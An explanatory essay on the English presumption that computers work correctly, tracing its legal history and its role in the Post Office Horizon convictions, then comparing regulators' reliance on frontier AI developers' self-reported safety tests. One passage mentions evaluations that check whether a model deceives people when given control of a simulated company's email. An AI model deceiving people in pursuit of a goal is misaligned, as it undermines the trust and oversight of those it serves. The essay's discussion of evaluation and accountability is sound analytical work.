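# Legal presumptions that computers work correctly and lessons for trusting AI safety claims

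## What does it mean for the law to presume that a computer works?

In criminal trials in England and Wales, the court treats a computer as having worked correctly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. Lawyers call such a rule a presumption, and this one (the "computer presumption") has applied in its present form since 2000. It became notorious through the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, self-employed contractors who run Post Office branches, on figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. A related problem has since arisen in AI regulation, where the companies that build the most capable systems also test them and report the results to governments. In both settings, one party runs the system and holds its records, and another has to decide how far to trust its output.

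### A shortfall on a printout

Suppose a woman manages a shop for a retail company. The company's accounting system prints a statement that the safe should hold £12,000, but it holds £9,000. Prosecutors charge her with stealing the missing £3,000. Nobody saw her take money and her bank account shows nothing odd. She tells the court that she took nothing and that the printed figure must be wrong. Under the present rule, as Green (2023) describes it in *Computer says guilty*, the court accepts the recorded shortfall as evidence of a real one unless the defendant can show that the computer was not operating correctly.

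The prosecution carries the legal burden, which is the duty to persuade the decision-maker of a fact or lose on that point. Here it must persuade a jury that the manager dishonestly took the money. The standard of proof is how sure the jury has to be, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the company sued her for the £3,000 instead, it would need to show only that its account was more likely than not. The company would ordinarily still carry the burden, because the principle in civil cases is that "he who asserts must prove", as a textbook checklist from Oxford University Press puts it.

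Before the jury considers any of this, the judge has to decide whether the printout is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made proper working a condition of admissibility, so a prosecutor who could not prove that the computer had worked properly could not use the printout as evidence. *Computer evidence*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, now treats doubts about a computer's reliability as a question of weight.

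A printout may also contain hearsay, which is a statement made out of court and offered as proof that what it says is true. Courts are wary of hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, and in criminal cases they admit it only under set exceptions. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence* (2017) sorts computer output into the results of calculations, information the machine was programmed to record, and information that a person entered. Only the last is hearsay. The shop's figure probably combines these types. An automatic log of card payments would not be hearsay, but the record of a delivery that an assistant keyed in by hand would need an exception, such as the one for business records.

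This distinction matters to the manager because the presumption covers the machine, not whether people entered the right numbers. Mason and Townley (2021), in *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures*, separate a challenge to what somebody typed from a challenge to the software that processed it, and point out that each needs its own witnesses. To argue that a colleague mistyped a delivery, the manager needs that colleague as a witness. Arguing that the software lost a transaction requires someone who knows the software very well, and the most likely candidates work for the company or its supplier.

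### What the presumption moves

A presumption is a rule that a court treats a fact as true until someone produces evidence against it, though some presumptions allow no contrary evidence. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes legal presumptions as "practical instructions" for how a court should proceed until a party has met a particular evidentiary burden. The computer presumption is rebuttable, meaning that a party can offer evidence against it.

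The presumption shifts the evidential burden, which is the duty to produce enough evidence to put a fact in issue. Similarly, a prosecutor in an assault case need not begin by disproving self-defence. The defendant has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecutor must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The barrister Marshall (2020) explains in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* that the evidential burden for a computer document falls on the party who objects to it. So the prosecution can put in the printout without calling a witness to vouch for the accounting system, and the manager has to raise the possibility of a fault.

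The legal burden stays with the prosecution throughout. American lawyers call the theory that presumptions work in this limited way the "bursting bubble" theory, which an evidence text on vLex attributes to the scholar James Bradley Thayer. It holds that a presumption requires the opponent to produce evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. Under Edmund Morgan's rival theory, the presumption shifts that burden too. The manager would then have to convince the jury that the system had failed, which English criminal law does not require.

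Once she has produced evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working correctly. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which invited views on changing the rule, says that if someone shows that the software might have been faulty, "the burden shifts" to the party relying on its output. "Shifts" is slightly misleading, because the prosecution had to prove the theft from the start, and that proof depended partly on the figure being correct. The presumption only excused the prosecution from calling evidence on that point. The Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), the consultation paper that first proposed the present arrangement, says the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer worked.

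Statements of the rule differ on how much evidence the manager needs. The Law Commission wrote of evidence that the computer "may not have been" working properly. A UK ministry press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, refers to "explicit evidence to the contrary". In Green's version, the defendant must show that the computer was not operating correctly, which is much harder than showing that it might not have been. The difference could decide the case for somebody who has never seen the inside of the system.

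The Law Commission's 1997 final report leaned towards a low threshold for rebutting the presumption. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Commission's view that it could "take very little" to rebut it where nobody could expect the accused to produce more. On that reading, the manager's testimony that she counted the cash every night and took none of it might be enough. Bohm and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer specialists, accept that the threshold is low in principle but complain that defendants have been unable to meet it in practice.

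The manager can lose even though the legal burden of proof never moves to her. She cannot inspect the code and does not know whether other branches have had the same trouble. A software error can also look like normal behaviour, so she may have nothing to describe beyond a figure she disputes. If the court wants something more definite, she cannot provide it, and the prosecution need not offer any evidence about the computer. The jury must still be sure that she stole the money, since she might have miscounted or an assistant might have taken it. But once the jury accepts that the shortfall is real, and she was in charge of the cash, there is little left to doubt.

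The law's main answer to her difficulty is disclosure, the duty to give the other side relevant material, even if it harms one's own case. In the shop case, this should cover the system's error logs and any complaints from other branches. The Law Commission conceded that the accused would often know nothing about someone else's computer, but thought this difficulty was not unique to computers. The defence could apply for an order to disclose the missing information. If the prosecution did not have it either, the judge could exclude the printout where admitting it would be unfair.

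Bohm and colleagues reply that a person who does not know which records exist cannot ask for them. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever holds the records. In its press release, the ministry blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and adds that no change to the presumption would protect against a party who misleads the court. That seems right, but the ministry also accepts in the release that changing the presumption could better equip defendants to question computer evidence and shift more of the work to the party supplying it.

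### Why courts presume anything

The usual justification for presumptions is that they save effort on facts that are nearly always true and rarely disputed. A New Zealand judge cited by Bohm and colleagues spoke of saving "the time and expense of proving the obvious". Presuming that computers work can save considerable court time. The Law Commission described a 1995 Crown Court trial in which the prosecution's evidence came from three types of computer, which were linked to machines in four English towns or cities and another in Oklahoma. Satisfying section 69 took between 15 and 20 hours of the five-week trial. Computer records now appear in so many prosecutions, from driving offences to fraud, that having to prove every device sound each time could slow the courts considerably.

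Another worry is that crimes would go unpunished. In *R v Minors*, a 1989 case that Mason and Townley quote, the judge observed that a computer often holds the only record of a transaction, and that much dishonesty would escape prosecution if courts could not readily use such records. He added that computers "must be regarded as imperfect devices".

The present rule does not depend on anyone having checked whether it is "nearly always true" that a computer worked. One leading textbook, *Cross on Evidence*, had confined the presumption to instruments of a kind commonly known to be in working order more often than not. Another, *Phipson on Evidence*, stated it without that limit. The Law Commission adopted Phipson's version, which courts had applied to speedometers and traffic lights, and saw no reason not to extend it to computers. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue that neither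 section 69 nor the presumption that replaced it reflects how software behaves. Even if most records are accurate, the argument from convenience is strongest where both sides accept the record, and is much weaker once the accused says that a particular figure is wrong.

Presumptions can also place a burden on the party better able to carry it. *Evidentiary Considerations*, in *Sources of Proof* (2014), part of an American practice manual, notes that one party to a lawsuit often knows more about a disputed matter or has better access to the proof. It adds that the initial allocation of burdens may unfairly require someone to prove a negative.

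Which side can more easily prove whether a computer worked depends on who ran it, but the presumption applies the same way in every case. In the shop case the company ran the system, so access to proof is a reason to make the prosecution show that it worked, which is the opposite of what the presumption does. But the Law Commission pointed out that the person who wants to use a computer document in court is often its recipient, who may know nothing about the computer, while the opponent may be better placed to explain it. If prosecutors rely on records from a fraudster's own accounting system, the presumption puts the burden on the fraudster, who has better access to the proof. If they rely on a telephone company's records in a burglary trial, neither side has much access.

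Proving that a large system has no relevant fault is close to proving a negative, as a prosecutor could fairly object. But a manager who has to find a fault in a system she cannot inspect is no better off, and the operator at least has evidence to produce. Bohm and colleagues list records of known bugs, audit reports and evidence of how the operator controlled changes to the software, and say that every professionally managed system has such material. Access to proof therefore justifies the computer presumption only when the party disputing the computer's reliability holds the records.

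### Frontier models and their developers' tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train and release these models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are their developers. Training a model means automatically adjusting a very large set of numbers, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model produces useful output. Programmers write the training procedure, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Inspecting the finished numbers does not yet reveal everything the model might do, so people find out largely by trying it.

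An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. Or they might give it control of a simulated company's email and record whether it deceives anyone in pursuit of a goal. The result depends on which tasks the testers chose, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which version of the model they used and how they scored it. Very often the developer makes all of those choices and keeps the logs.

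A regulator who receives such results is in roughly the same position as the court with the printout, because the party that built the system also ran the tests. If the regulator accepts the developer's report unless someone outside the company produces evidence against it, outsiders carry an evidential burden even if no statute imposes one. They may have little more access to the developer's records than the shop manager has to the accounting system. But a criminal court decides whether something happened, with a person's liberty at stake, and resolves doubt in favour of the accused, whereas a regulator has to estimate harm that may never occur and has no equally settled rule about whom doubt should favour. How much these differences matter largely determines how far the courts' experience applies to AI, and who should have to prove what when a developer claims that a model is safe.

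## How did English courts come to presume that computers work?

The computer presumption grew out of road traffic cases, in which English judges assumed that everyday instruments worked. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, later proposed treating computers the same way. Parliament repealed section 69, which had kept courts from applying the presumption to computer documents, but no Act lays down the presumption itself.

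### Speedometers, traffic lights and a breath tester

In *Nicholas v Penny* (1950), a police officer followed a driver and read the speed from the police car's speedometer. The prosecution offered no evidence that anyone had tested the speedometer, but the Divisional Court, which hears appeals from magistrates, held that magistrates could rely on the reading. *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964) was a civil claim about a collision at a junction with traffic lights. Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, said that a court should presume that a device of this kind, in active public use, is in proper order unless there is evidence to the contrary.

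Neither device ran software, and people could check both fairly easily. Anyone with a stopwatch and a measured mile could test a speedometer, and drivers who used a junction every day would notice if the lights stuck.

*Castle v Cross* (1984) came closer to computing, because it concerned the Lion Intoximeter, a machine that police used to measure alcohol in a motorist's breath. It contained a computer that turned an electrical signal from the breath analyser into a number. The Divisional Court presumed that the machine was in order and treated its output as real evidence, meaning the reading of an instrument rather than somebody's statement. But officers could check the machine, as Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords case *DPP v McKeown* (1997). It could produce air containing a known quantity of alcohol, and they tested it on that air before and after the motorist's breath. There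 is no such known sample for checking an accounting system's report of a shortfall, because the parties dispute how much money should be in the safe.

*Castle v Cross* also settled less than its later use suggests. The court approved *Phipson*'s broad rule about "mechanical instruments" and apparently thought *Cross* stated the same rule, but *Cross* limited it to instruments of a commonly reliable kind. The Law Commission noted that the court had not considered whether Intoximeters were of that kind. The Commission went on to apply the broader rule to computers, although the judgment it came from had not discussed how the two versions differed.

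### Section 69 in practice

Parliament took a stricter line on computers in the same year. Under section 69, a computer document could not be evidence of any fact stated in it unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's production or the accuracy of its contents. A prosecutor had to prove both conditions beyond reasonable doubt.

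A certificate was usually enough. Someone in a responsible position in relation to the computer's operation signed it, and needed to vouch for its contents only to the best of their knowledge and belief. A judge could require a witness instead.

The rules on computer evidence could still defeat a prosecution. In *Regina v Cochrane* (1992), a building society mistakenly credited too much money to the defendant, who made a series of withdrawals before anyone noticed. The cash machine checked the customer's PIN against a number on a central computer. Prosecutors called nobody who could explain how that computer worked, and the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal.

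Six months later the House of Lords, then the highest court, made the test much easier to meet. Police had found Marks & Spencer clothing and food worth £78.36 in a woman's car. She had no receipt but said she had paid at the St Albans branch. A store detective went through the day's till rolls and found no record of the clothing or of any food item at £12.57, the price of a joint of beef in the car. The tills were connected to a central computer. The detective knew how the tills operated and said the store had had no trouble with the computer, but did not claim to understand it technically.

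In *Regina -v- Shephard* (1992), Lord Griffiths held in the House of Lords that section 69 imposed an "affirmative duty" to produce evidence, so a prosecutor could not rely on a presumption that the computer had worked. But he also held that the detective's evidence was sufficient. A witness needed to know what the computer was required to do and be able to say that it was doing it properly. He suspected that courts would "very rarely" need an expert.

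In *Is computer always right?*, a letter to the legal and computing press, the forensic computer examiner Michael Turner objected that the detective was also the main prosecution witness. He also questioned whether tills fed by a central computer were really "of the simplest kind", as Lord Griffiths had called them. The objection has some force, because the case depended on what was missing from the till rolls, and a system that sometimes failed to record a sale would have produced the same gap. The system was unlikely to have lost a whole basket of shopping, but somebody who had only seen the tills working normally could not rule it out.

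*DPP v McKeown* and its companion case, *DPP v Jones*, concerned a computer with a known fault. In July 1992 the clock on the Intoximeter, the breath-testing machine at Widnes police station, was more than an hour slow. Sharon McKeown's two breath samples both read 78, against a legal limit of 35. Christopher Jones gave one sample at over four times the limit and refused to give another. The Divisional Court quashed both convictions because of the clock, and the House of Lords restored them. The Independent's *Computer evidence not vitiated by faulty clock* (1997) reports that, under Lord Hoffmann's test, a malfunction mattered only if it affected how the computer processed, stored or retrieved the information used to produce the statement in evidence.

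The result was sensible, because nobody disputed when the tests took place and the machine in McKeown's case had passed its calibration checks before and after. However, the evidence that the clock could not have affected the reading came from a director of Lion Laboratories, which supplied the machine. A motorist who suspected otherwise would have needed her own expert to challenge someone who knew the design.

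Lord Hoffmann also remarked that it was "notorious" that one needs no expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly. That is true when a computer will not start, but not when it prints an incorrect total that looks plausible.

### Five reasons for repeal

The Law Commission provisionally proposed repealing section 69 in 1995 and confirmed the recommendation in its final report in June 1997, giving five reasons. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, went back to the experts the Commission cited and concluded that it had misunderstood or misrepresented them. Christie is a determined critic of the presumption, but he quotes the passages at length, so readers can check his interpretation.

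The Commission's first complaint was that section 69 missed the main causes of error. It relied on Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who had written that most computer errors are either obvious or come from mistakes in the data people enter. Even if Tapper was right about errors in general, people correct obvious ones long before a trial, so those that reach court are disproportionately the ones nobody noticed. And if section 69 did too little about wrong data, Parliament could have added a check on data without removing the check on the machine. Christie also found that Tapper's remark came from a criticism of the rules for civil cases, which Tapper thought "extraordinarily lax".

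A stronger complaint was that computers had become too complicated to certify. The Commission took this point from Stephen Castell, who had studied computer evidence for the Treasury, and from *The Computer in Court*, a 1982 book by the barrister Alistair Kelman and the computer specialist Richard Sizer. Kelman and Sizer doubted that the manager of a large system could know enough to swear that it was working properly. But this is an odd reason to presume that it was, because if the people who run a system cannot tell whether it works, a court has less reason to assume that it does, and an outsider has little chance of proving that it doesn't.

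The same experts, Kelman and Sizer, wanted better safeguards. They proposed a sworn statement in seven parts, covering the qualifications of the person in charge, the system's make-up, the quality of its components, the testing of any custom-written software, the logging of updates, security, and how the particular printout was produced. An organisation could keep the first six parts on file and add the last when a case arose. As Christie points out, the Commission did not tell its readers that the book it cited argued for stricter proof. Kelman told him that the Commission never consulted either author.

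The 1995 paper had also raised a concern about trial tactics. Judges had told the Commission that determined defence lawyers could cross-examine the prosecution's computer witness at great length, and the Commission feared that they would raise "smoke-screens" about the fallibility of computers in general. The concern was reasonable, because the existence of software bugs is weak evidence that a particular printout is wrong. The Commission wanted the defence to make specific challenges to specific documents. Yet it noted in a footnote on *Cochrane* that where the prosecution does not know how a system works, "it may be impossible for the defence to find out".

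The Commission also took from Tapper the point that recipients of computer documents often cannot vouch for the sender's machine. He was again discussing civil cases, and in the same article he called the result in criminal cases "satisfactory". The difficulty was real, but a defendant facing someone else's records has it too. A narrower reform could have relaxed the test only for parties with no access to the computer.

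The two remaining reasons concerned defects in section 69 itself. First, an expert could rely on a computer's output to reach a conclusion without proof that the computer worked, but the output itself could not go into evidence without that proof. The Commission rightly called this inconsistent, but Parliament could just as well have fixed it by requiring proof in both situations. Second, the Divisional Court had ruled in *McKeown* that an irrelevant fault could make sound evidence inadmissible, but the House of Lords had corrected that four months before the report came out.

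Tapper supported admitting computer documents more freely, so Christie goes too far in presenting him as an opponent of the Commission's whole approach. The 1995 paper also quoted Tapper's view that worries about altered records should go to weight rather than admissibility, and reported his conclusion that countries without a special statute managed perfectly well. But a court can admit a printout without presuming that the computer worked, and can still expect the party relying on it to show why the court should believe it. In a passage that Christie reproduces, Tapper wrote that much must depend on testimony describing how the system operated. The Commission treated repealing the condition of admissibility and adopting the presumption as a single reform, but nearly all its arguments supported only the repeal.

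### The Post Office's letters

According to the Law Gazette, the Commission said the "vast majority" of respondents shared its belief that the new arrangement would work fairly. Christie lists five organisations that wrote in favour of repeal without replacement: the Post Office, the Inland Revenue, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Department of Trade and Industry. Most of them brought prosecutions, so they had a direct interest in making computer evidence easier to use.

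Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters in Parliament, has said that section 69 was repealed partly at the Post Office's request. The Post Office did ask for repeal. In a letter of 31 July 1995, the head of its criminal law division called the section "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The Post Office (1995) considered the requirements "far too strict" and said they could hamper prosecutions. It wanted courts to presume that the machine was working and leave the defence to argue otherwise.

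A second letter, dated 26 October, gave a more specific reason. Many sub-postmasters had begun to prepare their accounts on a computer that often only they used. If the Post Office prosecuted one of them for theft or false accounting, the accused might be the only person who could give the evidence that section 69 required. Without an admission or other direct evidence, the prosecution could then fail on what the letter called a technicality.

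This fairly described a computer that one person operated alone in a branch, but not Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and ran centrally for the Post Office from 1999. With Horizon, the Post Office could ask its supplier for a witness, while the sub-postmaster could see only the branch end of the system. The best reason the Post Office had given for the repeal was disappearing by the time the repeal took effect in 2000.

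The evidence supports a more limited version of Lord Arbuthnot's claim, that the Post Office asked for the presumption under which it later prosecuted. The letters do not show that the Post Office caused the repeal. The Commission had already proposed it in the consultation paper the Post Office was answering, and other bodies supported it too.

### The 1999 repeal and the 2003 Act

Hansard (1998) records that ministers welcomed the Commission's wider proposals on hearsay in December 1998, saying they would simplify the law and make more evidence admissible. The repeal of section 69 reached the House of Lords, sitting as a chamber of Parliament, on 26 July 1999. The minister, Lord Williams of Mostyn, said that advances in computing had made section 69 an increasingly difficult hurdle for both sides. He said the burdens on business of providing certificates and releasing staff for court were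 "believed to be significant", but gave no figures. Hansard (1999) records no other speaker before the House agreed.

Section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 ended section 69 without mentioning a presumption. The Act's official notes (1999) explain that the ordinary law of evidence, including the presumption, would apply instead. They use the Law Commission's low threshold for rebutting the presumption, which is evidence that the computer "may not have been" working properly, so a defendant should not need to prove an actual fault.

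The Criminal Justice Act 2003 then reorganised the law of hearsay. Section 117 lets a court admit a business document as evidence of what it states. Somebody must have created or received the document in the course of work, and the person who supplied the information must have had personal knowledge of it, or be someone who may reasonably be supposed to have had it. Anyone who passed the information on must have received it in the course of work. Stricter conditions apply to documents prepared for a criminal investigation or trial. The court can still exclude a business document if it doubts the document's reliability because of its contents, the source of the information or how the document came to exist.

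Under section 129, if the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the output is inadmissible unless the party relying on it proves that the information was accurate. For example, if the expected cash figure in a shop depends on deliveries that staff typed in, the prosecution has to prove that those entries were right. Section 129 addresses the Commission's complaint that section 69 did nothing about wrong data, but it does not require anyone to prove that the software processed the data correctly.

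Section 129 also preserves "the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated". Without those words, a prosecutor relying on a breath tester might have had to prove in every case that a technician had entered the right reference values. This presumption is narrower than the computer presumption, because a properly calibrated device can still have a software fault, and an accounting program is not obviously a mechanical device.

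### Whether the old cases covered software

The lawyer Stephen Mason has argued for years that the Commission extended the presumption beyond what the courts had decided. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, would limit it to classes of instrument that judges already accept as generally trustworthy without proof. He says judges have never accepted software in general this way, because computer scientists do not presume that all software is reliable.

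The Commission's best authority for presuming that computers work was *ex parte Osman*, an extradition case in which the Divisional Court considered records of the kind that a bank or stockbroker keeps. The judges said that where a long printout contained no internal evidence of malfunction, it "may be legitimate to infer" that the computer had worked correctly. The case did concern business computers, but it only allowed a court to draw an inference from a particular document, and that inference is weak where an error leaves no visible sign. The Commission acknowledged that important authorities had not been cited to the court. In *Shephard*, the House of Lords rejected the *Osman* approach while section 69 was in force, though Lord Griffiths did not rule out the presumption if the section were no longer there.

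Little has emerged since to settle the argument. Mason credits the lawyer Graham Smith with observing that, outside road traffic, there are few if any reported cases in which a party expressly relied on the presumption. Mason replies that this does not prove nobody used it. Most criminal trials produce no published judgment, and a prosecutor who benefits from a presumption has no need to mention it. Governments have nonetheless treated the rule as settled since 2000. Its legal basis is weak for a rule so widely accepted, and an appeal court could confine it to simple instruments without contradicting any of the three cases it began with.

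### Civil claims

Civil courts once had their own test under section 5 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968, which admitted computer records only on conditions that included proof that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed section 5 in 1995. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) says that, unlike in criminal cases, no presumption replaced it and the civil courts never adopted one.

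That contrast is less clear than it sounds, because Parliament did not enact a presumption for criminal cases either. Both repeals left the common law to fill the gap, and *Tingle Jacobs*, one of the cases behind the criminal rule, was a civil claim. Mason, who represented a bank customer in *Job v Halifax*, a 2009 county court case, recalls a lawyer raising the presumption in closing speeches. But a lawyer's argument does not establish a rule, and the Commission's 1997 recommendation concerned only criminal proceedings. The better view is probably that a civil court may presume that a familiar device worked, but nobody has established that it must do so for a complex system.

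Whether courts presume that computers work will make little difference in many civil cases. A company suing over a shortfall already has to prove its claim, and a judge can find its ordinary records persuasive without any presumption. The presumption matters more when the other side argues that the system itself is faulty. Mayer Brown suggests that the absence of a civil presumption may partly explain why Horizon's faults came out in civil litigation after years of criminal convictions. It can only have been part of the reason, because the civil claim also brought together hundreds of sub-postmasters, who could pay for an investigation that none could have afforded alone.

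## What part did the presumption play in the Post Office Horizon convictions?

The computer presumption let the Post Office prosecute sub-postmasters on Horizon's figures without first proving that Horizon worked. The presumption was probably not the main cause of the convictions. The Post Office also withheld records of faults, and when sub-postmasters challenged the system, Fujitsu staff vouched for it in court.

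Much of the detail comes from *Bates v Post Office*, a High Court claim by 555 sub-postmasters. Mr Justice Fraser's 2019 judgments in that claim supplied the factual basis for the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), which dealt with 42 criminal convictions.

### How a branch came up short

Horizon recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster declared the cash each day and completed a full statement at the end of each trading period, which lasted a week at first and later four or five weeks. The branch could not start a new period until the statement was complete.

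In its 2007 judgment against the sub-postmaster Lee Castleton, published by the National Archives, the High Court explained that a week's accounts balance if receipts minus payments equal the change in the value of the stock. Suppose a branch starts the week with £20,000 in cash and stock, takes in £50,000 and pays out £45,000, so it should end with £25,000. If Horizon records a £1,000 deposit twice, it will calculate £26,000 instead. It will then report a £1,000 shortfall, even though the sub-postmaster has correctly counted £25,000.

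Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to dispute a figure on the system. They could ring a helpline, but Fraser found that the Post Office treated shortfalls as undisputed debts even when callers challenged them. Sub-postmasters had to make up the shortfall themselves or have it taken from future pay.

The Post Office repeatedly told sub-postmasters that their contract made them liable for any shortfall. But the term disputed in the litigation made them responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for all losses caused by their assistants. Fraser held that the Post Office had misstated their liability, and called one set of its letters "oppressive behaviour". In practice, sub-postmasters had to prove that a shortfall was not their fault long before any court considered the matter.

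Some subpostmasters covered the shortfalls Horizon reported with savings or loans. Others could not pay, and declared cash they did not have so that their branches could keep trading. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting without having to prove theft.

### The receipts and payments mismatch

In 2010 the Post Office replaced the first version of Horizon, now called Legacy Horizon, with Horizon Online. The new version soon developed a fault that made discrepancies disappear from branch accounts. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates most of the incidents to between August and October 2010.

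Suppose Horizon expected £10,000 in cash and the sub-postmaster counted £9,500. The terminal showed a £500 discrepancy and gave the option of moving it into a holding account (local suspense) until somebody settled it. If the user cancelled, the software cleared the discrepancy from the terminal without entering it in the holding account. If the user then continued into the next period in the same session, the new accounts opened with £9,500 in cash and no discrepancy.

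The branch now falsely appeared to have balanced, although the Post Office's central accounts still showed the missing £500. Total receipts no longer matched total payments, which gave the bug its name. The bug could hide a surplus in the same way. The sub-postmaster might suffer only later, if the Post Office corrected its books by charging the branch for a loss that its own records no longer showed.

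Staff at both companies knew about the bug. According to a 2010 note considered at a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office, it was affecting about 40 branches, and nobody had told them. The note set out three remedies. Fujitsu could write the missing value into a branch's accounts, but this might raise questions about "tampering". The Post Office could recover or refund the money through its normal processes, but branches might then realise that Horizon could lose data. Or the Post Office could write off the losses, although some branches might be owed money.

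The note also warned of the effect on continuing legal cases, and said that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Fraser concluded that the two companies withheld the information so that the Post Office could go on asserting Horizon's integrity. Fujitsu wrote an internal note, *Receipts and Payments Mismatch* (2025), at the Post Office's request after a BBC documentary in February 2011 about sub-postmasters pursued for losses. The public inquiry into the scandal later published it.

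Other faults were visible at the counter. A sub-postmaster named Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, told the High Court that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals and it had disappeared from the system. The Post Office insisted that this could not have happened, but Fraser believed him. In about 2000, branches reported sales that nobody had made. Fujitsu blamed the operators, even though Royal Mail's own engineers saw these "phantom" transactions at one of the branches.

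### Lee Castleton

Castleton took over a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in 2003. Early the next year Horizon began to show repeated shortfalls. He rang the helpline many times to say that the computer was at fault, and he wanted the Post Office to investigate it. Instead the Post Office suspended him and sued him for nearly £26,000. By the time of the trial he could not afford lawyers, so he represented himself, without a computer expert.

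Fujitsu held the records he most needed. When it investigated a fault reported through the helpline, it opened a document called a PEAK, and PEAKs fed into a higher-level Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to obtain both, but Fraser heard no evidence that it had disclosed either in any civil or criminal case before *Bates*.

The High Court decided Castleton's case in January 2007. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. This rule came from the law on agents, who must account to the people they act for, so the burden would have fallen on him even without a presumption that computers work. The judge also heard evidence in Horizon's favour from Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support specialist, who testified that she had found no sign of a system fault. The judge concluded that Horizon had worked properly and the losses were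 real. After the trial, Chambers wrote in an internal note that Fujitsu had blundered by not disclosing all the relevant evidence it had.

The case left Castleton with a debt of £309,807, most of it legal costs, and he went bankrupt. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Castleton (Appellant/Claimant) and Post Office Limited and another (Respondent/Defendant)* (2026) records that the bankruptcy was annulled in January 2023. He was back in the Court of Appeal in April 2026, in a dispute over how the High Court should try his new claim.

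### Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, from 2005. In January 2008, auditors found a shortfall of more than £74,000. She had at first suspected her staff of stealing. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her trial for theft opened at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

Her lawyers asked for fuller transaction data and details of Horizon's known faults, and they instructed a computer expert, Charles McLachlan. The prosecution supplied transaction records for only part of the period in which the losses had built up. Her lawyers argued more than once that she could not have a fair trial without more disclosure, but the judges let the case go ahead. McLachlan could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but he had no fault records to test them against.

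The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, who rejected McLachlan's suggestions one after another. The jury heard about one earlier bug, but Jenkins said that Fujitsu had fixed it and that he had found no trace of it in Misra's records. In summing up, the judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money. He also asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was "fundamentally robust and reliable". The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

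The jury heard nothing about the receipts and payments mismatch. Jenkins had written a paper on it less than two weeks before the trial opened, and a Post Office manager had emailed that paper to the company's criminal lawyers three days before the opening. The bug was in Horizon Online, so it cannot have caused losses that auditors found in 2008. But the prosecution was asking the jury to trust Horizon in general, while Jenkins, its own expert, was dealing with a fault that had corrupted accounts at dozens of branches. He later told the inquiry that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him.

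Two months before the trial, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He considered an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. If people thought the company doubted its own system, he wrote, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". The head of criminal law received a copy. The Post Office did not commission an independent review until 2012.

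### What the High Court found

The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) examined the system itself. Fraser found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect on those accounts. Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust". Horizon Online was slightly better, but until February 2017 it did not justify the Post Office's stated confidence in it. He found a material risk, under both versions, that the system had caused the shortfalls in branch accounts.

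He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied. Inserted transactions would appear in the accounts as the sub-postmaster's own, so a prosecutor could no longer assume that a sub-postmaster had made every entry under their name.

Fujitsu had better evidence all along in its audit data, which recorded every keystroke at the counter. Obtaining it took time and money, and the Post Office relied on management reports instead. Fraser called those reports confusing and contradictory, and could think of no sensible reason not to consult the audit data when a sub-postmaster disputed an account. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

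The parties had settled shortly before he gave this judgment. The trial had dealt with what Horizon could do and had done across the network, not with the cause of each claimant's losses.

### The quashed convictions

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, began sending sub-postmasters' cases to the Court of Appeal after considering Fraser's findings. In April 2021, the court ruled on 42 of them and quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. In the other three, it held that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution.

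The 39 succeeded on the grounds that a fair trial had been impossible and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. The CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* quotes the court as calling the failures of investigation and disclosure "so egregious" that they tainted every Horizon case. The court also said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. It had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss, and left defendants to prove otherwise without the documents they needed.

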